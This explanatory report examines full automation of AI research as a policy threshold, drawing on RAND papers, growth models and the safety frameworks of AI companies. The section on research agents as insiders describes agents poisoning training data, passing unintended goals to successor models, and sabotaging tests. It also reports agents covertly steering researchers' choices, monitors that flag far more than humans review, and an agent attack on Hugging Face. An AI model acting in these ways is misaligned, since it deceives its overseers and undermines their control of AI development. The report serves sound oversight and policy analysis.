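# Full automation of AI research and development as a threshold in RAND's work

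## What full automation of AI research means and why it might be a threshold

AI research and development ("AI research") is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable, from choosing questions to training and testing models. Full automation of AI research is the point at which AI systems can do all or nearly all of that work without human researchers. Several writers on AI policy, including some at RAND, a US policy research institute, treat this point as a possible threshold because an AI system that can do AI research can help build a better system, which then does the research even better. This feedback loop is usually called recursive self-improvement.

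The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that once machines could design better machines, an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define such an explosion as the compression of years of AI progress into months or less. According to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026), 23 of 25 AI experts in a 2025 survey said that automating AI research could lead to one. The sample was small, and the experts said only that an explosion was possible. Economists now dispute Good's certainty that one would follow.

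### The work and what a threshold can measure

In each cycle of a research project at an AI company, somebody chooses a question, designs an experiment to answer it, writes the code, runs it on a cluster of chips and judges whether the result belongs in the next model. AI systems have taken over these tasks unevenly. Coding went first. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The record on judgement is more mixed. In some situations AI systems predict better than human experts which research ideas will succeed, yet OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers finish in hours or days. Running the experiment mostly takes chips and waiting time, and extra automated labour does not remove the need for either.

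A threshold might measure the share of this work that AI does, whether AI can do all of it, or how much the work speeds up as a result. AI could easily reach a threshold on one of these measures without reaching it on the others.

The share depends heavily on what one counts, so figures for one company in one year range from 0% to more than 90%, and all of them could be right. Alongside the 80% of code, Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of its research work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026. In a guest post on the economist Noah Smith's blog that September, the futurist Ramez Naam read Anthropic's chart as showing that Claude, the company's AI model, collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none fully autonomously.

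Ability means what AI systems could do if a company let them. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, describes systems that could substitute for any remote research worker at a leading AI company, which is full automation in the sense of "all". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, add the condition that the AI's improvements must at least equal those of human researchers at equal cost. They also point out that a company could keep its human researchers after that point because of regulation or slow adoption. AI systems would then be able to do all the research while their share of the work stayed well below 100%.

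Acceleration is how many times faster AI progresses with AI help than without it. Some AI companies include a direct test for it in their safety rules. It probably matters most for the consequences, but nobody can infer it from the share of research that is automated.

### Why "nearly all" differs from "all"

If a share *f* of the work becomes instantaneous and human researchers do the rest at their old pace, a project takes 1 − *f* of its former time, so the speed-up is at most 1/(1 − *f*). If AI does its share only ten times faster than people did, the project takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/10 of its former time, so the speed-up is smaller.

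| Share of work AI does | Speed-up if AI is instantaneous | Speed-up if AI is ten times faster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.2 |
| 100% | no limit from human work | 10 |

At 90%, for instance, the right-hand figure is 1/(0.1 + 0.09), or about 5.3. If AI is only ten times faster than people, automating the last percentage point raises the speed-up slightly, from 9.2 to 10. If AI is instantaneous, automating that point removes a ceiling of 100 on the speed-up. The gap between "nearly all" and "all" therefore widens as AI systems get faster, as they would under the feedback loop.

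The arithmetic assumes that the list of tasks is fixed and that human researchers can all work usefully on whatever remains. Forethought makes the second assumption too: when AI can do 95% of tasks, the last 5% would get 20 times as much human effort. In practice, a few hundred engineers may not help much with a single decision that needs good taste. But humans may not have to do the remaining tasks for long. Chan and colleagues cite economic modelling by Davidson and others in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle produce an explosion despite such bottlenecks. They add that no data show which tasks will stay hard to automate.

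Once AI research no longer needs humans, the limit becomes the size and quality of the automated workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate its size from OpenAI's capacity to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ.

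That estimate assumes expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's, which may well be false at first. Forethought considers a case in which an AI system must "think" for thousands of seconds to match one second of a human expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. In that case, a company could reach full automation and notice little acceleration until its running costs fell.

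### When the loop sustains itself

A larger workforce gives research a one-time speedup. For research to keep accelerating, each improvement must increase the workforce by a larger factor than it increases the difficulty of the next improvement. Forethought gives the example of one AI researcher who writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after it eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second doubling needs only three papers, it takes 1.5 months, and each later doubling is shorter still.

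The general version uses one number, *r*, which is how many times software capability doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of capability therefore needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the last. But the workforce has also doubled by then, and time is effort divided by workforce, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

If the first doubling takes 6 months, the next two take about 4.2 and 3.0 months when *r* is 2, and about 7.1 and 8.5 months when *r* is 0.8. When *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes 6 months and growth is exponential. With *r* at 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 20 months, which is impossible. Physical limits would push *r* below 1 at some point, though nobody knows how much progress would come first.

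Full automation could still be dangerous if *r* is below 1. Forethought works through a case in which *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling of software capability after full automation takes one month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but capability still grows about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

This model assumes that AI does all of the research, in the strict sense, and that the stock of chips is fixed. It treats a gain in quality as equivalent to a gain in the number of researchers, keeps *r* constant, and ignores researchers who duplicate each other's work. If humans still did any fixed share of the research, the ceiling in the table above would apply again.

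Forethought cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that *r* is 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. It also cites central estimates for other kinds of software, from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for solvers of logic problems. Its own best guess, before allowing for a fixed number of chips, is 1 to 4. Chan and colleagues rely on later work by Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9, though two of the three 90% intervals extend well below 1. These estimates measure how efficiently models can be trained, but the number of automated researchers depends more directly on how efficiently models can be run.

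Chan and colleagues use the averages of the Ho and Whitfill figures to calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. One input looks generous because it implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by about 2.6, even though Chan and colleagues warn that extra researchers duplicate effort. If output were proportional to headcount and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold rise would take closer to two years, a modest change compared with the effect of a true *r* below 1.

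### The computing-power objection

The main objection is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. Ten million automated researchers sharing a fixed cluster may spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development computing power for final training runs, and the other 90% for experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. The historical record is also a doubtful guide to *r*. The chips available to researchers multiplied throughout the period, so some of the progress attributed to research effort in the estimates may have come from the additional hardware.

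Forethought has several replies. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed cluster can run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. With abundant labour, a lab could choose experiments better, catch bugs before a run, and stop runs early. Some improvements, such as better prompting or better software tools around a model, need little computing power.

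The first reply is weaker than it looks, because useful experiments may have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they do, an efficiency gain makes both cheaper but also larger, and the queue for compute stays as long as before. Chan and colleagues say the limited data available suggest that, under this assumption, software alone could not produce an explosion, but they consider it unclear whether the assumption holds. The dispute therefore depends on how much a small experiment reveals about a large model, an empirical question that AI companies are best placed to answer.

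Forethought concedes that having a fixed number of chips lowers its best guess for *r* to between about 0.5 and 2, a range that includes the critical value.

Training time raises a similar difficulty, since a frontier run can take three months or more. Forethought replies that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten runs. A thirtyfold gain, for example, might cut a run to a third of its length and leave a tenfold gain for improving the model. But the runs would have to keep getting shorter. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord shows that growth cannot become infinite in finite time unless the time each loop takes rapidly approaches zero. He also identifies a class of growth that the simple split at *r* = 1 leaves out, which is faster than exponential but not explosive in that sense.

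### How strong the loop was in 2026

The *r* condition describes a world after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop already sustains itself while people are still part of it. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" to mean that AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training chips.

Their test multiplies three quantities, and the loop passes if the product exceeds 1. The first is the return to research, which they put at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second is the response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency, which they put at 6.5 using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The third is the extra research effort that one more index point brings. There is hardly any direct evidence for this quantity, so they calculate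 the value needed to pass. Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives about 0.15, which means each point must raise research productivity by at least 15%.

For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude had made them about four times as productive, which is a compound gain of 9% per point. The gain would have had to be about ninefold to meet the 15% condition. The authors think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising, so an average over the period may understate the gain from the latest models.

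This result deserves little weight. The paper also lists a newer estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that estimate in the formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the bar to about 7%, below the 9%. Faster growth in research effort would raise the bar, and OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models rose a hundredfold in six months. Two of the paper's authors work at METR, an AI evaluation organisation, which published a note in which they call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

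Naam is more sceptical. He estimates that the loop would need to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself, but going from 9% to 15% is less than a twofold increase. Much of his evidence comes from OpenAI's internal records. On research tasks that would take a person under 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. The task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was still roughly 15 minutes in July 2026, whereas extrapolating from benchmark scores would have predicted about four hours. Naam grants that the two sets of tasks differ, but a sixteenfold gap is a good reason not to infer research ability from benchmarks.

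Chan and colleagues, writing in the same month, say that productivity gains have not reached the level needed for an explosion but that newer systems are likely approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so the two estimates are not independent.

There is some evidence that AI is already accelerating AI research. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes a guess from a METR report on Anthropic that AI caused perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration in the company's progress. The report is hard for outsiders to check because it relies on Anthropic's internal capability index and on private data. The acceleration it describes is also compatible with a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself, because AI can make research faster without each new model adding enough to keep the pace rising. Determining whether the loop can sustain itself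 would require figures on how AI companies divide their research spending between salaries, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on spending to run AI researchers.

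## What RAND's publications say

Since 2024, RAND publications have discussed AI systems that help build better AI, but they don't share a definition of the threshold. It is sometimes AI that contributes to its own improvement and sometimes AI that does most of the work. Both are lower thresholds than full automation, whether "full" means "all" or "nearly all". The publications range from a short commentary to a peer-reviewed report, and they give their authors' views, not an institutional position.

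### The wording in 2024 and 2025

The earliest of these publications is *How AI Can Automate AI Research and Development*, a commentary by Gaurav Sett from October 2024. OpenAI had just released a preview of o1, a model with much better reasoning than its predecessors, and had indicated that o1 could do very well in the company's coding interview for research engineers. AI tools were already generating half of the code at Google. Sett expected companies to move from such tools to agents, AI systems that carry out complex tasks with little human oversight. AI research suits agents because it advances mostly through experiments, and much of the work of building and running them is easy to specify and score. Agents could later also generate hypotheses and analyse results.

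Sett thought the effects at the time were minor, but he wrote that automation "could eventually produce a major compounding effect", in which each generation of AI helps companies reach the next one faster. He did not make this prediction conditional on AI doing all or nearly all of the work.

In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd published "Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems" in RAND's expert insights series. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work, so their subject is much wider than AI research. The five problems are sudden "wonder weapons", shifts in the balance of power, non-experts who can build weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act as agents in their own right, and instability along the way to AGI. Mitre and Predd also doubt that developers would know when they had crossed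 a threshold.

*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a threshold for AI research itself. It is part of RAND's peer-reviewed series of research reports, but it was written jointly with the Centre for Future Generations, and only three of its eleven authors list a RAND affiliation. It describes four milestones that people associate with AGI: AI that matches humans at AI research, at the non-physical parts of science generally, at cognitive work, and at all work including physical labour. For the first milestone, Negele and colleagues write that progress could accelerate dramatically when AI systems can "automate most of their own improvement".

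Taken literally, "most" could mean 51% of the work or 99%. Those shares imply very different speed-ups, so "most" is too vague to serve as a threshold. Acceleration is again a predicted consequence.

Another passage sets an even lower bar, predicting a positive feedback loop if AI can "reliably contribute" to designing, testing and training better systems. The two passages are compatible, since a weak loop can exist long before AI does most of the work. But neither explains how to check whether the milestone has been reached, and the report's long glossary has no entry for the automation of AI research or for recursive self-improvement.

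Negele and colleagues use a working definition of AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work, which they consider plausible between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier. They call full automation of AI research and development an intuitive definition and note that researchers often use it in informal conversation, but they find it too narrow because AGI should also enable large-scale automation outside the AI field.

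RAND researchers think AI research might be automated before the rest of science. Training logs and experiment settings are already machine-readable, so a model could in principle review every experiment a company has run, while a human researcher sees only a small fraction of them. Benchmarks also give quick feedback on whether a change helped. This advantage is smaller for work that benchmarks measure poorly, such as deciding which question is worth a month of computing time on a cluster.

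Negele and colleagues relied on METR's finding that the length of software task that AI can complete half the time doubles every seven months. The trend reaches month-long tasks by 2031, which they thought was "perhaps sufficient to automate large portions of AI R&D". That date already looks late, because *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, put the doubling time at roughly four months. If that pace applied from when Negele and colleagues published, AI would reach month-long tasks in late 2028 or early 2029. However, succeeding at half of a set of software tasks is weak evidence of research ability, given how far OpenAI's internal results fell short of benchmark trends.

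They are also cautious about how much acceleration would follow. They cite an estimate of a 40% chance that automated research could compress three years of progress into four months, a ninefold acceleration. They contrast this with interviews in which eight leading AI researchers disagreed substantially about timing and speed but generally agreed that AI could in theory take over core engineering tasks.

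Their policy advice depends only on AGI being plausible in the near term, not on any of these numbers. They want the President of the European Commission to commission an "AGI Preparedness Report", ideally delivered within six months. It would cover how Europe can gain economically from AGI without losing its sovereignty, prepare its institutions, and support international stability.

### The October 2026 paper

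RAND's fullest treatment, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), came almost a year later. It examines how much AI systems already contribute to their own improvement, sorts those contributions into a taxonomy and proposes policies. Like Mitre and Predd's essay, it is in the expert insights series.

The paper's summary describes recursive self-improvement as AI systems "contributing to their own improvement". This definition includes the feedback loop, and the predicted consequence is that capabilities could improve faster than institutions can adapt. Contributing is a much lower bar than doing nearly all of the work. AI may well have met it already, since the paper says that AI is automating "meaningful components" of AI research, and code that helps train the next model is presumably a contribution. Yet the paper also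 discusses what would happen if systems "begin" to contribute, so it seems to mean something stronger than coding.

The paper's first finding is that several frontier labs report that AI generates most of their new code, but "no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors". Those two missing abilities are the closest RAND comes to describing full automation. They are also more useful than "most" as a criterion, because an inspector could in principle look for them. The finding covers only "disclosed" systems, which is an important limit because AI companies use their most capable systems internally before releasing them.

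Evidence from the following month supports the finding but suggests that the remaining gap is small in some areas. According to Pistillo and colleagues, people at AI companies still set the higher-level directions and make the most consequential decisions. In one Anthropic project, however, AI agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful role left for a human was setting the direction. Company-wide averages could hide a nearly closed loop, because people may take part in most of a company's research while AI leads every task in one line of it.

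It may also become hard to tell who sets a research agenda. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which researchers covertly assigned AI agents an option to favour, and the people working with those agents chose that option 86% of the time. Some of them would presumably have chosen it anyway, so the figure overstates the agents' influence. Still, if a research manager approves nearly everything an agent proposes, the agent is mostly setting the agenda, even though the manager is formally in charge.

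A taxonomy handles this better than a single threshold because it allows for different kinds and degrees of self-improvement. Pistillo and colleagues report that the RAND paper identifies an agent's "autonomy level" as one determinant of how much oversight it needs, and they liken this to Epoch AI's scale of automation levels. They also cite the paper when they propose tracking what an agent can use without human approval, such as computing power, training runs and evaluation suites. An agent that makes code run faster on AI chips can do limited damage even without close supervision, whereas one that designs new model architectures and has its own chips to test them on could shape the next generation of AI.

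### The missing data on acceleration

Sarma and colleagues also conclude that it is unclear how much AI is accelerating AI research. They find no systematic reporting, from frontier labs to leading hardware vendors, on three quantities:

- the share of the work that AI does
- the computing power that goes to experiments directed by AI
- how much of the improvement in models traces back to ideas that AI generated

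Companies publish the share of work most readily, but it is the least informative of the three measures. Data on computing power would show whether automated researchers are running experiments or waiting for chips, which is central to the dispute over whether software alone could produce an intelligence explosion. Tracing ideas would distinguish AI that types faster from AI that has better judgement. This would be the hardest to measure, because a typical improvement mixes suggestions from people and models, and somebody would have to decide how to assign credit.

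In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR attributed perhaps 80% of the company's recent acceleration to AI. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), which accompanies a radio interview with Rachel Steratore, describes that acceleration as Anthropic's models improving on certain tasks about twice as fast that year as in previous years.

These figures give a rough estimate of the speed-up from AI. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI's growing role added 0.8, so the pace without it would have been 1.2. Dividing 2 by 1.2 gives a speed-up of about 1.7. The speed-up compared with no AI help at all would be somewhat higher, since researchers were already using AI in the earlier period. A speed-up of 1.7 is roughly what would result if AI did 40% of the research instantly and humans did the rest at their old pace. Pistillo and colleagues note that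 Claude was by then writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged.

So a share above 90% can coincide with a fairly modest acceleration, at least when only code is counted. Because the estimate covers one company and most of the decisive evidence in METR's assessment was redacted, RAND's verdict of "unclear" still seems right for the whole industry.

In the RAND paper, Sarma and colleagues respond to this uncertainty by choosing policy options that perform well across a range of plausible trajectories. A government could adopt them without deciding in advance whether an intelligence explosion is coming. Reporting requirements would fit this approach because they would give the government warning if progress turned out to be fast. If progress turned out to be slow, the downside would be some paperwork and some risk of exposing trade secrets.

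Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report the level of automation for each type of research task, flag any line of research in which AI leads every task, and list the decisions that only humans may authorise. They also suggest planting flawed proposals among those that AI agents submit, to measure how often the humans in charge reject them. In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency recommended that the state require reporting of automation levels. These measures would keep governments informed of a gradual change without anyone having to say when full automation had arrived.

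### Research agents as insiders

Sarma and colleagues write that AI that conducts research inside labs is "already a security problem". Research agents have insider access to a lab's most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who compromised one could steal from the lab, as a human insider could, but could also subtly influence how future AI systems develop. For example, an agent that helps prepare training data might introduce a flaw that the next model learns. If that model then helps build its successor, the flaw could spread long after the lab has removed the original agent.

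Pistillo and colleagues argue that an agent could cause the damage without an outside attacker. If it had goals that its developer did not intend, it could pass them on in the same way or sabotage the tests meant to catch them. They stress that this risk does not depend on recursive self-improvement or an intelligence explosion.

Human review of these agents is limited. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. That ratio is less alarming if most flags are harmless and the software that selects the 50 works well, but Anthropic has not extensively evaluated the summarisation and human review steps. Pistillo and colleagues cite the RAND paper, among other sources, for the concern that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch. Apollo Research tests such monitors for Anthropic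 and OpenAI, so it has a professional interest in the subject, but the review figures come from Anthropic.

People can also be slow to act on a warning that reaches them. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, yet the run continued for another two and a half hours. A burst of 5,000 flags would take 100 weeks to clear at Anthropic's usual rate of 50 a week. Staff would surely work faster in an emergency, but probably not fast enough to keep up with agents that continue to act.

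A security safeguard that started only at full automation would come too late, because an agent can have broad access while humans still choose every research question. The danger depends on what the agent can reach and how closely people watch it, so its level of access is a better trigger than the share of research that AI does.

### Whether anyone would notice the crossing

The threshold also matters to strategists because the first state to automate AI research might gain a lead that its rivals could not overcome. A rival that believed this would have a reason to act before that state crossed the threshold. The glossary by Negele and colleagues includes one proposal of this kind, "Mutually Assured AI Malfunction", in which states threaten to disrupt each other's dangerous AI projects. The name echoes mutually assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine under which a full-scale attack guarantees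 catastrophic retaliation.

In a 2025 commentary, RAND's Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued against threatening to attack AI projects, partly because there is no obvious trigger point. Such a threat works only if both sides can recognise the act that would trigger it. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but full automation of AI research would happen gradually inside a company, and a satellite could not distinguish a data centre full of automated researchers from one that serves ordinary customers.

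Sett warned in 2024 that tracking automation from outside would be challenging because companies guard proprietary knowledge. The reporting gaps that Sarma and colleagues describe suggest it had not become much easier two years later. A rival government would have to guess whether a company had crossed the threshold, and it could attack one that had only automated its coding or respond months after a real crossing. An accused company could not easily prove that it had not crossed, because pointing to the humans who still approve its research agenda would not help much if they approve almost everything.

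Mitre and Predd doubt that developers would know when they had crossed the threshold. This makes the problem worse, because even a perfectly placed spy could learn only what the company knows. Their doubt is reasonable. A company can find out whether it still needs its human researchers only by running some research without them and comparing the results, which could take months. And if the cost of running automated researchers fell gradually, research would not suddenly speed up when the company crossed the threshold.

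Intelligence agencies might steal unpublished company data that would help show whether the threshold has been crossed, although METR had Anthropic's cooperation and still produced only a rough estimate. A very fast acceleration would eventually show up in products or weapons, but only after the crossing, when a threat meant to prevent it would already have failed.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, April 2026), an expert insights paper, argues that the United States should aim to avoid strategic disaster on the path to AGI "regardless of the course it takes", rather than try to win the race or slow it down. It calls for the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and to develop ways to counter an adversary's rapidly evolving AI-enabled military capabilities. The abstract mentions neither automated AI research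 nor a threshold for it, and the strategy does not obviously need a trigger.

Unlike a threat of attack, resilience is useful whether the threshold is crossed in 2027, in 2040 or without anyone noticing. Its main weakness is that its success depends on the size of the first mover's lead. Frelinger and Mueller blame the all-out race on the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will have an overwhelming and enduring advantage. A prepared state can absorb the shock and catch up if that expectation is wrong, but defences built beforehand might not hold if it is right and automated research turns a lead of a few months into one of many years.

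## The thresholds of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

RAND's papers describe AI that takes over AI research, but they don't specify who should decide when that has happened. In practice, AI companies decide for themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a largely voluntary document that sets capability thresholds (levels of AI ability) and the safeguards the company will apply once a model reaches them. All three have thresholds for AI research, some based on whether AI could replace researchers and others on how fast progress has become. A company can therefore cross a threshold while people are still in charge of the research, or automate most of the work without crossing any.

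### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and sets a "High" and a "Critical" level for each. A model reaches High on self-improvement when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. A researcher with an assistant is still in charge, so High is close to the low bar in RAND's 2026 paper, where AI systems only have to contribute to their own improvement.

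OpenAI's Critical threshold is recursive self-improvement, which it equates with "fully automated AI R&D". Either of two indicators is enough to meet it. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is a model that causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the shortened time, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

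One of these indicators can be met without the other. A superhuman research agent would not make progress five times faster if it were too expensive to run in large numbers or spent its time waiting for chips. Progress could also become five times faster while people still chose every research question. A company in that position would have crossed OpenAI's Critical line, but it would not have automated its research by RAND's criterion, which requires AI that sets its own research agenda and designs its own successors.

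At the High threshold, OpenAI does not deploy a model until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. At the Critical threshold, the safeguards must also cover development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. For self-improvement, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards, and a board committee provides oversight.

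The lagging indicator would confirm the problem very late, because three months at five times the 2024 pace would bring 15 months of progress before anybody could call the acceleration sustained. OpenAI therefore has to rely on the leading indicator, which is vaguer. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique published online, argues that OpenAI gives no criterion for telling a superhuman research scientist from models that are already superhuman at narrow tasks, and that it never defines the mitigations that would meet the Critical standard. If those mitigations are undefined, a halt would have no clear end point, which would probably make executives more reluctant to declare a model Critical.

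In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for tightening its safeguards: its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. Neither reason was about self-improvement. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company's new monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs.

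OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten framework by early December. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the company was still using the old labels on 5 November, when it rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical and noted that the model's predecessor had been rated High. The self-improvement levels therefore seem to be unchanged.

### OpenAI's research goals

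OpenAI also has two research goals that are easy to confuse with these levels. The first is an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached this goal. The second is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Reaching either goal does not oblige the company to add safeguards.

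The intern falls well short of full automation in either sense, but it may satisfy some of RAND's looser wording. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported OpenAI's claim that AI agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. By that count, agents do 75% of the work, which is "most" of it, the word Negele and colleagues used for their first milestone. But OpenAI's output has not necessarily quadrupled, because agents are cheap enough to try things that nobody would have paid a person to try, and some of that work is presumably worth little.

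Three days of agent work for every human day also closely resembles an assistant for every researcher, so the intern may be close to the High threshold. OpenAI does not think it is near the Critical threshold. In a blog post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company wrote that "Fully autonomous RSI is not happening today" (RSI is recursive self-improvement). OpenAI added that it should not pursue such autonomy until it can do so safely.

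OpenAI's 2028 goal of building an automated researcher is very close to its own Critical level. An automated researcher need not be superhuman, but a company that builds one will want to improve it. If it became superhuman, OpenAI would have to halt development unless it had already specified adequate safeguards.

### Anthropic's test of a doubled pace

Anthropic has changed its threshold for AI research several times. Its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, had none. Anthropic added one in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. The lower level covered AI that could fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher level covered AI that could dramatically accelerate the scaling of models.

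In February, Anthropic (2026) reported in its log of changes to the policy that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold. It conceded that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessment was "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. The new test was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

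Anthropic therefore raised the threshold just as models were approaching the old one, which is a fair reason for suspicion. In Anthropic's favour, the old test was a poor proxy for the danger, because a company that automates its most junior work may not speed up much. The current policy also has a separate threshold for AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity for subterfuge. Anthropic expects it to apply first to systems used inside AI companies, where they could tamper with the training of their successors. This threshold covers the insider risk that Sarma and colleagues describe, and it does not depend on how much research AI has automated.

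The sentence about two years of progress could have meant that AI doubles the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic's engineers had already reported a fourfold gain in a survey. In April Anthropic said that it meant the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, no longer relies on the years 2018 to 2024. A model can cross the current threshold in either of two ways:

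- **Substitution.** Anthropic's models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- **Acceleration.** Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities overall to improve at twice the baseline rate, and it is plausible that automated research is a substantial cause, so that the trend would probably lead to still greater acceleration.

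The first is full automation in the sense of "all", at least for those two job titles. Executives could still set the research agenda, so RAND's criterion is slightly stricter. The cost allowance makes Anthropic's threshold easier to meet than that of Cunningham and colleagues, who require AI to match human researchers at equal cost. Anthropic would cross its threshold even if its human staff were still cheaper.

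The second has two baselines. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions, and also twice as fast as the best sustained pace it has seen without them, over at least three generations of models. In July, Anthropic clarified what happens if AI greatly speeds up progress but the overall pace is flat or falling. If a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress and AI research made up the loss, progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but the threshold would not be met. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might just continue, and that it wants to catch the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement. It admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

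### What a doubling requires

Doubling the rate of progress is much harder than doubling a single year's gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Fitting two such years of progress into one would take an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Automated researchers can improve algorithms quickly but cannot quickly build data centres. If computing power still only triples in a year, algorithms have to improve by the remaining factor of 27, which is three triplings instead of one. Algorithmic research therefore has to run three times as fast for overall progress to run twice as fast. OpenAI's fivefold test requires ten triplings a year instead of two, so if computing power still provides only one, algorithms have to provide the other nine.

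The speed-up formula for partly automated work then shows how much of the research AI would have to do:

| Test | Overall pace | Pace of algorithmic research | Share AI must do if instantaneous | Share AI must do if ten times faster than people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's doubling | 2 times | 3 times | 67% | 74% |
| OpenAI's lagging indicator | 5 times | 9 times | 89% | 99% |

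So Anthropic could cross its acceleration threshold while people still did a quarter of the research, whereas OpenAI might need AI to do nearly all of it to cross its own. The figures for OpenAI are less reliable, because they use Anthropic's illustrative baseline and the step from o1 to o3 may not fit a model of steady triplings. Both rows also leave out the time that experiments spend waiting for chips. Including it would raise the share of research that AI must do.

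### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

In 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended stock-market filing that it had not identified any current model as having exceeded the threshold, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The company was still evaluating the data and warned that it might reach the threshold soon.

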